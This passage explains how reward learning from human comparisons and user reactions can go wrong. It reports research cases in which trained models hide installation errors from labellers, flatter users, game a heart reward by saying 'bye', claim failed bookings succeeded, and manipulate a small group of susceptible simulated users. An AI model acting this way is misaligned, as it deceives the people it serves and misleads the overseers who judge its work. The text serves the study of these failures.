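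In one of their examples, an agent installs software and a labeller judges its work from a log. The agent can turn off error messages, so an empty log could mean either that the installation failed or that the agent never tried. Suppose a working installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. Suppose also that the installation works half the time, and that a labeller who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure. The labeller then values the empty log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

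| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.0 |
| Installs with error messages on | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs with error messages off | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Training on this labeller's choices favours hiding the errors. With these numbers, the honest installation scores higher only if the labeller suspects a hidden failure behind more than 80% of empty logs. More comparisons won't help, because they only make the estimate of 2.5 more precise.

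Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better because the labeller overestimates its results by more than they would overestimate the best policy's. Suspicious labellers can cause a different fault, overjustification, in which the agent does worse in order to look less bad. In another example, a successful installation normally prints no message, and a suspicious labeller assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print a long log that the labeller would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole meeting proving that they did last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

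They assume that what the labeller sees depends only on what happened. They then prove that if training produces a policy that looks best but isn't, it must show at least one of these two faults when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

One remedy is to include the labeller's limited view in the observation model. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated labellers in four versions of the installation examples. Standard training produced the wrong action in all four, while the corrected version produced the right one in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction also required knowing exactly what the labeller believed, which nobody knows for a real person.

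Even that knowledge may not be enough. When an installation works, the log looks the same whether error messages were on or off. If the labeller thinks the two are equally likely, their choices depend only on the average value of the two cases. A value of 6 in both cases fits the choices as well as 2 with messages on and 10 with messages off, but an agent trained on the second pair would learn to turn the messages off.

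### Judges who reward agreement

A labeller who sees everything relevant may still prefer an answer for the wrong reason. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) began by testing whether five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gave in to their users' opinions.

| Test | What the user did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on solutions, arguments and poems | Claimed to like, dislike or have written the text | Feedback was more positive if the user liked or had written the text, and more negative if they disliked it |
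| Factual and mathematical questions | Questioned the assistant's answer and asked if it was sure | Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Open questions | Suggested a wrong answer while expressing doubt | Accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest fall for Llama 2 |
| 15 famous poems | Named the wrong poet | Assistants often repeated the error, although they could identify the poet when asked |

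These are old models, and the tests don't show why they behaved this way. Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for training helpful assistants. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the labeller's choice when the others were equal. The model predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

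Agreement with the user was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer won, though not always the best predictor. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but even an effect that small could influence training. If agreement raised the chance from 50% to 56%, the Bradley-Terry formula would give it an extra reward of ln(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24. Training could then increase the reward by making the model agree more in every conversation where the user has an opinion.

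Sharma and colleagues also directly tested the reward model behind Claude 2 and human judges on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they wrote a bare correction, then generated a correction with an explanation and a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake. The reward model scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. People who compared the explained corrections with the falsehoods also usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

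This test was deliberately difficult. The researchers had chosen each false answer from 4,096 attempts by its score on an earlier reward model, and the people couldn't look anything up. However, they had no personal stake in the misconceptions, and a user who holds the mistaken belief might be easier to please with a false answer.

#### How much of this comes from preference training?

Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured went down. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes went up. Some sycophancy existed before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed to it.

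The reward model could have been much better at rejecting sycophantic answers. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers told a model to write sycophantic answers and had the reward model pick the best of 4,096. About 75% of the chosen answers still agreed with the misconception, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge chose.

More recent evidence suggests that different kinds of sycophancy have different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it at 13 points in the training of five families of open models. The tendency to drop an answer because the user objects was largely absent from models trained only on general text, but present in every model with further training. When the objection named an alternative, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as weakly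 held ones. But further training includes learning from example answers as well as from preferences, so this result doesn't show that comparisons alone are responsible.

Deciding whether an assistant's change of mind is sycophantic takes judgement, since an assistant ought to reconsider when a user has a point. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and found five ways of measuring sycophancy, but no research on whether people perceive the measured behaviour as sycophantic. The problem is still serious enough that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users.

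### Judges who disagree

Training normally combines the choices of many labellers into one reward model, which gives each answer a single number. Suppose 51% of people mildly prefer answer A to answer B, while A serves the other 49% badly. If each person picks the answer that suits them, the fitted gap between the rewards is

ln(0.51 / 0.49) = 0.04 in favour of A

If A is better than B by 1 point for 51% of people and worse by 10 points for the other 49%, its average effect compared with B is 0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 10 = −4.39. The reward model still ranks A first, because the comparisons record which one each person prefers but not by how much.

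A gap of 0.04 may look too small to matter, but its effect depends on the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. For a choice between two answers, the result of training is

new odds of A = old odds × exp(gap / weight of the penalty)

If the model starts by giving both answers equally often, a weight of 1 leads it to answer A 51% of the time, the same split as among the labellers. A weight of 0.01 leads it to answer A 98% of the time, so a nearly even disagreement between people can become a nearly uniform answer for everyone.

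*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats such disagreement as one kind of hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples include the labeller's identity, the day of the week and a passing error of judgement. The pet robot owner's tiredness, which made a "no" hard to interpret, would also count.

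In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on university admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of customers feel this way, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 in favour of leaving the grant out. The gap would be the same even if the other 20% couldn't afford to study without the grant.

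#### An election that nobody planned

With more than two answers, the reward model's ranking also depends on which other answers are in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, standard preference training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives.

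Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share won against A | Share won against B | Share won against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A to B. If the developers had left out C, A would have gotten the highest reward. B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the developers would have chosen it without realizing that their training method combines people's preferences as a voting rule does.

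Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, the averages become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, so A, their favourite, wins. A labeller who knows how the training works therefore has a reason to exaggerate, for example by voting against a good answer that competes with their favourite.

Disagreement does no harm if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee this match from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons leave out how strongly people feel, which may seem a minor loss with one labeller but becomes important when some people's gains have to be weighed against other people's losses.

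### What the chosen option was better at

Training on praise raised the question of whether "good" stands for a reward or an advantage. Comparisons raise it again in a different form. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people choose the clip with less regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour:

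regret = best value possible from the start of the clip − (rewards during the clip + best value possible from its end)

Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for each step and starts five steps from its destination. In one clip it moves two steps closer, and in the other it moves two steps further away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the first theory predicts an even split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. With these values, the formula predicts that 98% of people will choose the clip in which the van gets closer, which seems much more plausible.

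To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, where reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. They collected 1,812 comparisons of short clips from 50 people who had understood the game. The average prediction error, measured as −ln P (lower is better), was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Regret therefore predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, but it left most of the variation unexplained. The regret model also needed fewer comparisons to produce good driving. However, one grid game can't show how people judge essays. Using regret also requires assuming that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is hardest when they lack expertise.

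The choice of theory matters because the two can imply different goals. If every step of the van's journey earned +1 instead of −1, the totals for two equally long clips would rise by the same amount, so a theory based on summed reward would predict the same choices between them. But the best plan would then be to keep driving for ever. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often make every run of a task the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did.

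*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the software assumes they judge by summed reward, the software learns an approximation of the optimal advantage rather than a reward. The optimal advantage is how much worse an action is than the best one. COACH's advantage compares the action with the robot's usual behaviour instead, but both measures already include the action's later effects.

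A perfectly learned advantage does no damage when used as a reward, since the best action in every situation scores 0 and all others score less. But small errors can bring back reward cycles in a program that adds up rewards. If a step forward scores +0.1 and the step back scores −0.05, for example, the program gains 0.05 each time it repeats the two steps. Choosing the action with the highest learned advantage, without adding up rewards, avoids this. TAMER chooses actions the same way, using predicted praise.

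For a single answer from a language model, the two theories agree. Both options start from the same prompt and end the task, so the option with the larger total reward also has the smaller regret. The theories differ in longer conversations, where a labeller may prefer a reply that asks a useful question, although it contains no information yet, because it will improve the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that common training methods treat each reply as if nothing followed it, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. That would be a mistake if the reward model had learned a reward, but it is reasonable if the labellers' choices already took the rest of the conversation into account.

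### Replacing or repairing the comparisons

Developers can change who judges, what the judges look for, or what the reward model learns from them. The simplest change is to ask more people about each pair and take the majority answer, which reduces random errors but amplifies errors that most labellers share. If five labellers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 84% of the time. But if a persuasive falsehood lowers each labeller's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

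#### Written principles and AI judges

Written principles can give every judge the same standard, for example to prefer an accurate answer even if the user won't like it. The people who write the principles then settle in advance disagreements whose outcome would otherwise depend on the mix of labellers. Lang and colleagues mention such documents, including Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's model spec, as a reason it can make sense to treat many labellers as a single judge.

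In a small test, Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. The reward model then selected less sycophantic answers. On the misconceptions, it was still much worse than a perfect judge, and such an instruction doesn't help when a reward model can't tell which answer is true.

Another language model can apply the principles in place of a person, judging far more pairs without the effects of boredom. By 2023, Anthropic had replaced part of its human data in this way, training Claude 2's reward model on AI judgements of harmlessness and human judgements of helpfulness. But an AI judge trained on human comparisons may have picked up the same bias towards agreement. It may also share the misconceptions of the model it is judging, especially if both were trained on similar text.

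Neither method lets the person judging an answer see how it was produced. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements with a few expensive ones in which the labeller sees everything. They also suggest letting labellers question the model about what it did, but this helps only if the model answers truthfully, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

#### Rewards that a program can check

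For some tasks, developers can replace the judge with a program that checks the answer to a sum against the known result, or runs code through a set of tests. The reward doesn't depend on whether the user will be pleased, so a model gets no reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. Developers now use these rewards widely for mathematics and programming.

A check covers only what its designer thought to test, so code can pass every test and still fail on a case they left out. This is reward hacking without any human error of judgement. Many goals are also hard to express as a check. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a simulated robot's backflip, but the result was less elegant than a backflip learned from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

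Comparisons can therefore help correct a programmed reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a flawed reward function and uses preferences between complete runs to repair it. Its experiments use simulated preferences that follow the true sum of rewards, so they test the repair without human error. They don't show how well it would work with labellers who misjudge what they see.

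#### Modelling the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues still use comparisons, but their reward model predicts a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single number. The range is wide where labellers' choices conflict. Developers can then train the language model to avoid answers that might be very bad, even if their average value is high.

They tested this on Anthropic's public data, in which some labellers were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include the labeller's instruction, so the instruction was hidden context. They then counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to make a language model give harmful answers.

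| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with labellers about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of values, both, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of values, both, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the low end of its predicted range roughly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with the standard model, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. Predicting a range was no improvement by itself. These figures are for reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

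Judging by the low end would also help the students in the Pell Grant example, if the model had learned that leaving out the grant is disastrous for some of them. In other cases it could let a small group with extreme views veto what everyone else reads. Since the range comes from comparisons, it can show that people disagree about an answer without reliably showing how much the answer matters to each side. To find out how much the grant matters to a low-income student, the company would have to ask students directly or look at what happened to those who weren't told about it.

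## When the system learns to produce the reaction itself

Unlike most paid labellers, users who click a thumbs-up and owners who stroke a pet robot are interacting with the system themselves. Their reactions are better evidence of what real users like, but the system can also influence these people and so change how they react.

If strokes are the reward, training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before a stroke. Some of that behaviour will be what the designer wanted, such as clearing the table well. But that takes a long time to learn, and a pet robot can already whimper or tilt its head. If whimpering brings more strokes, the robot will learn to do it by trial and error, without needing a plan or any model of what its owner feels.

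### Misreading a reaction and changing it

In most of the errors described so far, the software misinterprets a reaction the owner would have had anyway. For example, it might infer from an owner's habit of stroking the robot that the owner loves its chirps. A better sensor or observation model would help with these errors, but not necessarily with a robot whose behaviour changes the owner.

Suppose a contented owner strokes the robot 20% of the time when it rests quietly. If it whimpers, they stroke it only 10% of the time at first, but they start to worry about it. As long as it keeps whimpering, they then stroke it 60% of the time. If a stroke is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the long-run values are

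resting quietly: 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2

whimpering: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.5

The robot learns to keep its owner worried even though the sensor reads every stroke correctly and the software credits the right action. A designer could teach the software to recognise and ignore worried strokes, but training would then favour any other way of affecting the owner that the designer had overlooked.

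The result depends on the discount factor. TAMER, which counts only the immediate reaction, would predict 0.2 for resting and 0.1 for whimpering, so the robot would rest. Ignoring later rewards therefore removes the benefit of slowly changing someone's mood, but it does not prevent influence that works immediately, such as a compliment.

### Training a chatbot on hearts

The best measurements come from chatbots, because a company can give different versions of a model to different users and count their reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, counting the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot attached to messages.

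They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. People whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get one, and raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough to learn from. Every message without a heart was labeled 0, so messages to a satisfied user who never leaves hearts count against the chatbot. Silence likewise counted against a correct action when a program misidentified its trainer's style.

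Across ten earlier chatbots, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often real users gave hearts. But none of the ten had been trained directly on hearts, so this doesn't show that the scores stay reliable once a chatbot is trained to raise them.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3. The versions differed in the weight on predicted hearts.

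| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with weight 0 | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from users. Hearts are rare, so the 28% gain means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

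The "bye" figures show a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. People presumably meant the heart for the conversation, but the reward model linked it to the farewell. In some conversations, the most heavily trained version said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often.

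This is the same misreading as in the earlier case of Cobot, because the heart went to the last message just as Cobot's rewards went to its last action. The change in tone is harder to classify. The trained versions became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A lonely user may be better off with a warmer reply, or may be giving hearts to a chatbot that has become less useful to them, as the fall in helpfulness suggests. The user gives the same heart in either case, and Han and colleagues didn't measure how the users fared.

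They suggest rewarding hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness, rather than adding the two scores together. That should stop the chatbot from earning hearts with a pointless "bye". It would have less effect on flattery, which the helpfulness model may also score highly because labellers tend to favour answers that agree with the user.

### Thumbs and the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI met a similar problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and the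 next day it began restoring the previous version.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The post gives no weights, but an example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.84 to 0.66. If it makes up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.60, even though the main reward's scores haven't changed.

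OpenAI's two accounts of the update differ slightly. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, presents thumbs ratings as something OpenAI already used to teach its models. Three days later, OpenAI wrote that the update had introduced them as an additional reward. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the update to be the first time thumbs ratings had served as an extra reward, and called including them at all "risky".

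Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No test before launch measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, which it has since called the wrong decision.

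The trial with users couldn't have settled the matter. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the chatbot. If training on thumbs ratings makes a model more flattering, a trial that counts those ratings will probably show an improvement. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they didn't come from those ratings.

It isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward. The update also changed how the chatbot used its memory of past conversations and brought in newer data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't describe a version trained without the thumbs reward. Meta's three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so they are better evidence that rewarding a reaction changes how a chatbot behaves.

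OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which could catch advice that pleases someone today and goes badly next month. But training a program on long-term satisfaction can also reward it for changing the person, as the whimpering robot illustrates. The further ahead the program counts reactions, the more it can gain this way. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may report being satisfied with it for years.

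### Finding the users who respond to manipulation

Averages over a million users can hide what happens to a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues looked for effects on small groups of users, using only simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). An experiment with real people would have been expensive and, in some of the situations they studied, possibly unethical.

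The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the Llama model on the best- and worst-rated conversations using KTO, a method that uses single answers marked good or bad and doesn't need comparisons between answers. They then repeated the process with new conversations.

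| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking over a personal problem | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had gone through |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
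| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking case resembles that of the agent that turned off its error messages, because the user saw the chatbot's claim but not the failed booking.

The advice case is the clearest example of changing a reaction. The simulated user was undecided. If the chatbot persuaded them to go ahead, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which raised the chatbot's reward. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic.

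In most of the experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. For the conversations about personal problems, the researchers also tried a mixed population, in which some users rewarded it and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% rewarded the harmful behaviour, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave appropriate advice to everyone else. The descriptions of those users hinted that they were gullible, but the result held when the researchers removed the hints.

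Having few susceptible users gives little protection because the chatbot can behave differently with different people. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate encouragement +1 and sound advice −1, while the other users do the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice produces an average rating of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and adapting to each user produces an average of 1. The average gain is only 0.04, but the rating rises by 2 in every conversation with a susceptible user. If the chatbot can distinguish the two groups from its input, its ratings from the other users don't fall.

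When developers pool the choices of anonymous labellers, the majority can overrule a minority, as with the students who needed the Pell Grant. Training on feedback from users can instead single out the minority. Williams and colleagues point out that a model trained on paid labellers usually has no information about the person judging it, so it can learn only tricks that work on labellers in general.

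Two obvious safeguards worked poorly. The researchers added ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some cases, but the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the second model was less likely to catch.

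Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. This is unsurprising, because the tests didn't present the chatbot with the kind of user who brought out the behaviour.

These experiments can't show how common the problem would be in practice, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for the simulated users. The original model was also small by current standards, although larger models with up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results. But if a few real users reward harmful answers and the conversation reveals who they are, ordinary training would still favor a model that treats them differently.

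### Learning from what users write next

A heart or a thumbs-down doesn't show what the user would change, but a written reply often does. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues, mostly from Meta, classified the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of the messages, users retried an earlier request and gave some feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

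Their main method uses replies to correct the model's answers rather than trying to collect happy replies. If a user answers "add some statistics", the model rewrites its original answer to include them, and the rewrite is marked as preferred over the original in a preference comparison. This works like a push on a robot arm, because the user's reply gives a direction and the software constructs the corrected version. Training is also less likely to teach the model to flatter, since a pleased reply isn't rewarded by itself.

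Jin and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters this way. Ten people, who each judged 50 exchanges, preferred it to the original model 72.6% of the time. A second method, which scored answers with a profile of each user's past preferences, reached 74.0%.

Only some of these gains came from the feedback. In a larger test, an AI judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's. The original model won 32.5% of the time, one trained on rewrites made without the user's reply won 46.3%, and one trained on rewrites that used the reply won 52.0%. So training on rewritten answers gave about 70% of the improvement even without the user's reply.

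The researchers also relied on filtering out weak examples, including any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. Without this filtering, the gains fell from 23.4 points to 2.5 on their own test and from 17.7 to 3.3 on standard ones. The users' replies were therefore useful mainly in combination with a reward model rather than as a replacement for one.

#### Evidence that replies are noisy

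Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got a less favourable result in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They took conversations in which users had complained, and used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new answers from either the original request alone or both the request and the complaint. They then trained two smaller models on about 20,000 of these answers. The table shows the results for complaints from WildChat. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer, harder questions from real users.

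| Trained model | Test | New answers without the complaint | New answers with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B | WildBench | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B | WildBench | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Training on the complaints improved the model's answers to the short questions but worsened its answers to the difficult ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users in WildBench state clearly what they want, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

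Even finding the feedback was difficult. In whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini found about 36% of the cases the researchers had marked, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback. Some users also praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused, so a program that reinforces praised answers would learn to give harmful ones.

#### Whether the judge can see the improvement

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is better than such tests suggest and that the judges are at fault. They had two models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without. The smaller model fixed it in 53% with feedback and 26% without.

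They then took the cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the problem and asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the corrected one only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A judge that misses the original error has no basis for preferring the corrected revision and may choose the one with the better style.

Liu and colleagues' own data are consistent with this. On conversations from another collection, a reward model scored the answer written with access to the complaint higher than the one written without it only 19% of the time when it was given just the original request, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint.

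But "fixed" on real conversations means roughly that the revision did what the user asked. A model that has seen the request will do this more often, even if the user is wrong. People who checked these verdicts also agreed with them only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence is stronger for answers into which the researchers had inserted an error. For those answers, kappa was 0.81, and feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

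The two studies also measure different effects. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure whether feedback improves the answer it refers to, while Liu and colleagues measure whether training on it improves answers to other questions. Many complaints may help fix the original answer without improving others through training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues judged only 47.9% of the feedback relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest was about personal taste, such as a request for a vegan recipe from a user who hadn't mentioned being vegan.

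#### Assigning blame within an answer

One advantage of written replies is that they can show which part of an answer was at fault. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the model itself to find it. For each word or fragment of its original answer, they calculate

signal = ln(probability of the fragment given the user's reply / probability without it)

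Suppose a user asks for only a yes or no, the model answers "Yes, water is wet", and the user objects. Once the objection is in the model's input, the probability of "Yes" might rise from 0.8 to 0.9, a signal of +0.12. The probability of the next word, "water", might fall from 0.5 to 0.05, a signal of −2.3. Training then keeps the "Yes" and discourages the rest. A preference comparison would only mark the whole answer as worse.

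Training on 14,000 real conversations with this method raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, from 49.3% to 51.9%. A 4-billion-parameter version's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on a set of hard questions fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. The gains are mostly modest. Kleine Buening and colleagues also report that the method can adapt a model to individual users, though they tested this only on simulated users.

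The method assumes that the model answers better after seeing the user's reply. However, Sharma and colleagues found that models often drop a correct answer when a user objects. If a user wrongly insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model gives in, the method would train it to say "Sydney" before anyone objects.

#### Complaints about justified refusals

A few errors of this kind can do a lot of damage, as when users object to a justified refusal. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on users' replies in WildChat, without any paid comparisons. In a sample of 10,000 replies, 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

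The larger of their two reward models was competitive with conventional ones. It scored 69.7% on a hard test that penalises preferring style over accuracy, while the best conventional model they tested scored 62.8%. On an older, more general test, it scored 86.0%, while the conventional models scored up to 95.1%.

Before training, the researchers corrected 572 of the 186,000 examples (about 0.3%), in which a user had complained about a correct refusal. Without the corrections, the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring correct refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so it had learned to score refusals lower in general. The users had expressed themselves clearly and the software had interpreted them correctly, so the error lay in treating what they wanted as the right answer.

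### Companion robots

Makers of robot pets now advertise that their machines adapt to their owners' reactions. Moflin, a small furry robot from the Japanese electronics company Casio, and the Familiar, a prototype, are both said to adapt to touch, voice and mood. That description could fit several different designs. A stroke might change the robot's "mood" for a few minutes or move it along a programmed course of development. It might instead reinforce whatever the robot did last, and only this design could teach the robot to seek strokes.

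There seems to be no published test of whether either robot learns to get more reactions from its owner. Evidence that owners become fond of a robot wouldn't show this, just as the mood ratings at the day centre couldn't show what Paro had learned. An owner may also get better at reading the robot and mistake their own learning for the robot's.

A useful test would resemble Meta's comparison, with some owners getting a robot that learns from their strokes and others an identical one with its learning switched off. After a few months, the experimenters would compare how often people stroked the robots, how often the robots whimpered or interrupted, and whether the owners slept or felt better. If strokes and interruptions rose together while the owners felt no better, the robot would have learned to produce the reaction.

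A robot pet has some advantages over a chatbot here. It has a small number of behaviours, so a designer can list the ones that work by causing worry and exclude them from the learning. It also learns from only one household, which limits how quickly it can discover a trick by trial and error. But it can interrupt its owner at any time of day, whereas a chatbot mostly waits for a message.

### Consent

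A person who presses a "good" button during a lesson knows that they are teaching. Someone who taps a heart may only mean to be polite, and someone who winces may not notice it. The people in WildChat agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to GPT models, but they could hardly have foreseen each later use, such as training a reward model on their complaints.

Telling people that their reactions train a system changes how they react, which is a drawback for the experimenter. The people who watched Cui and colleagues' taxi didn't know what their reactions were for, whereas the museum visitors who thought their faces would train the character made expressions that were easier to read. Jin and colleagues likewise expect users to give more written feedback once they know a model learns from it. Full disclosure may therefore turn some implicit feedback into explicit feedback,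 at least until people forget what they were told.

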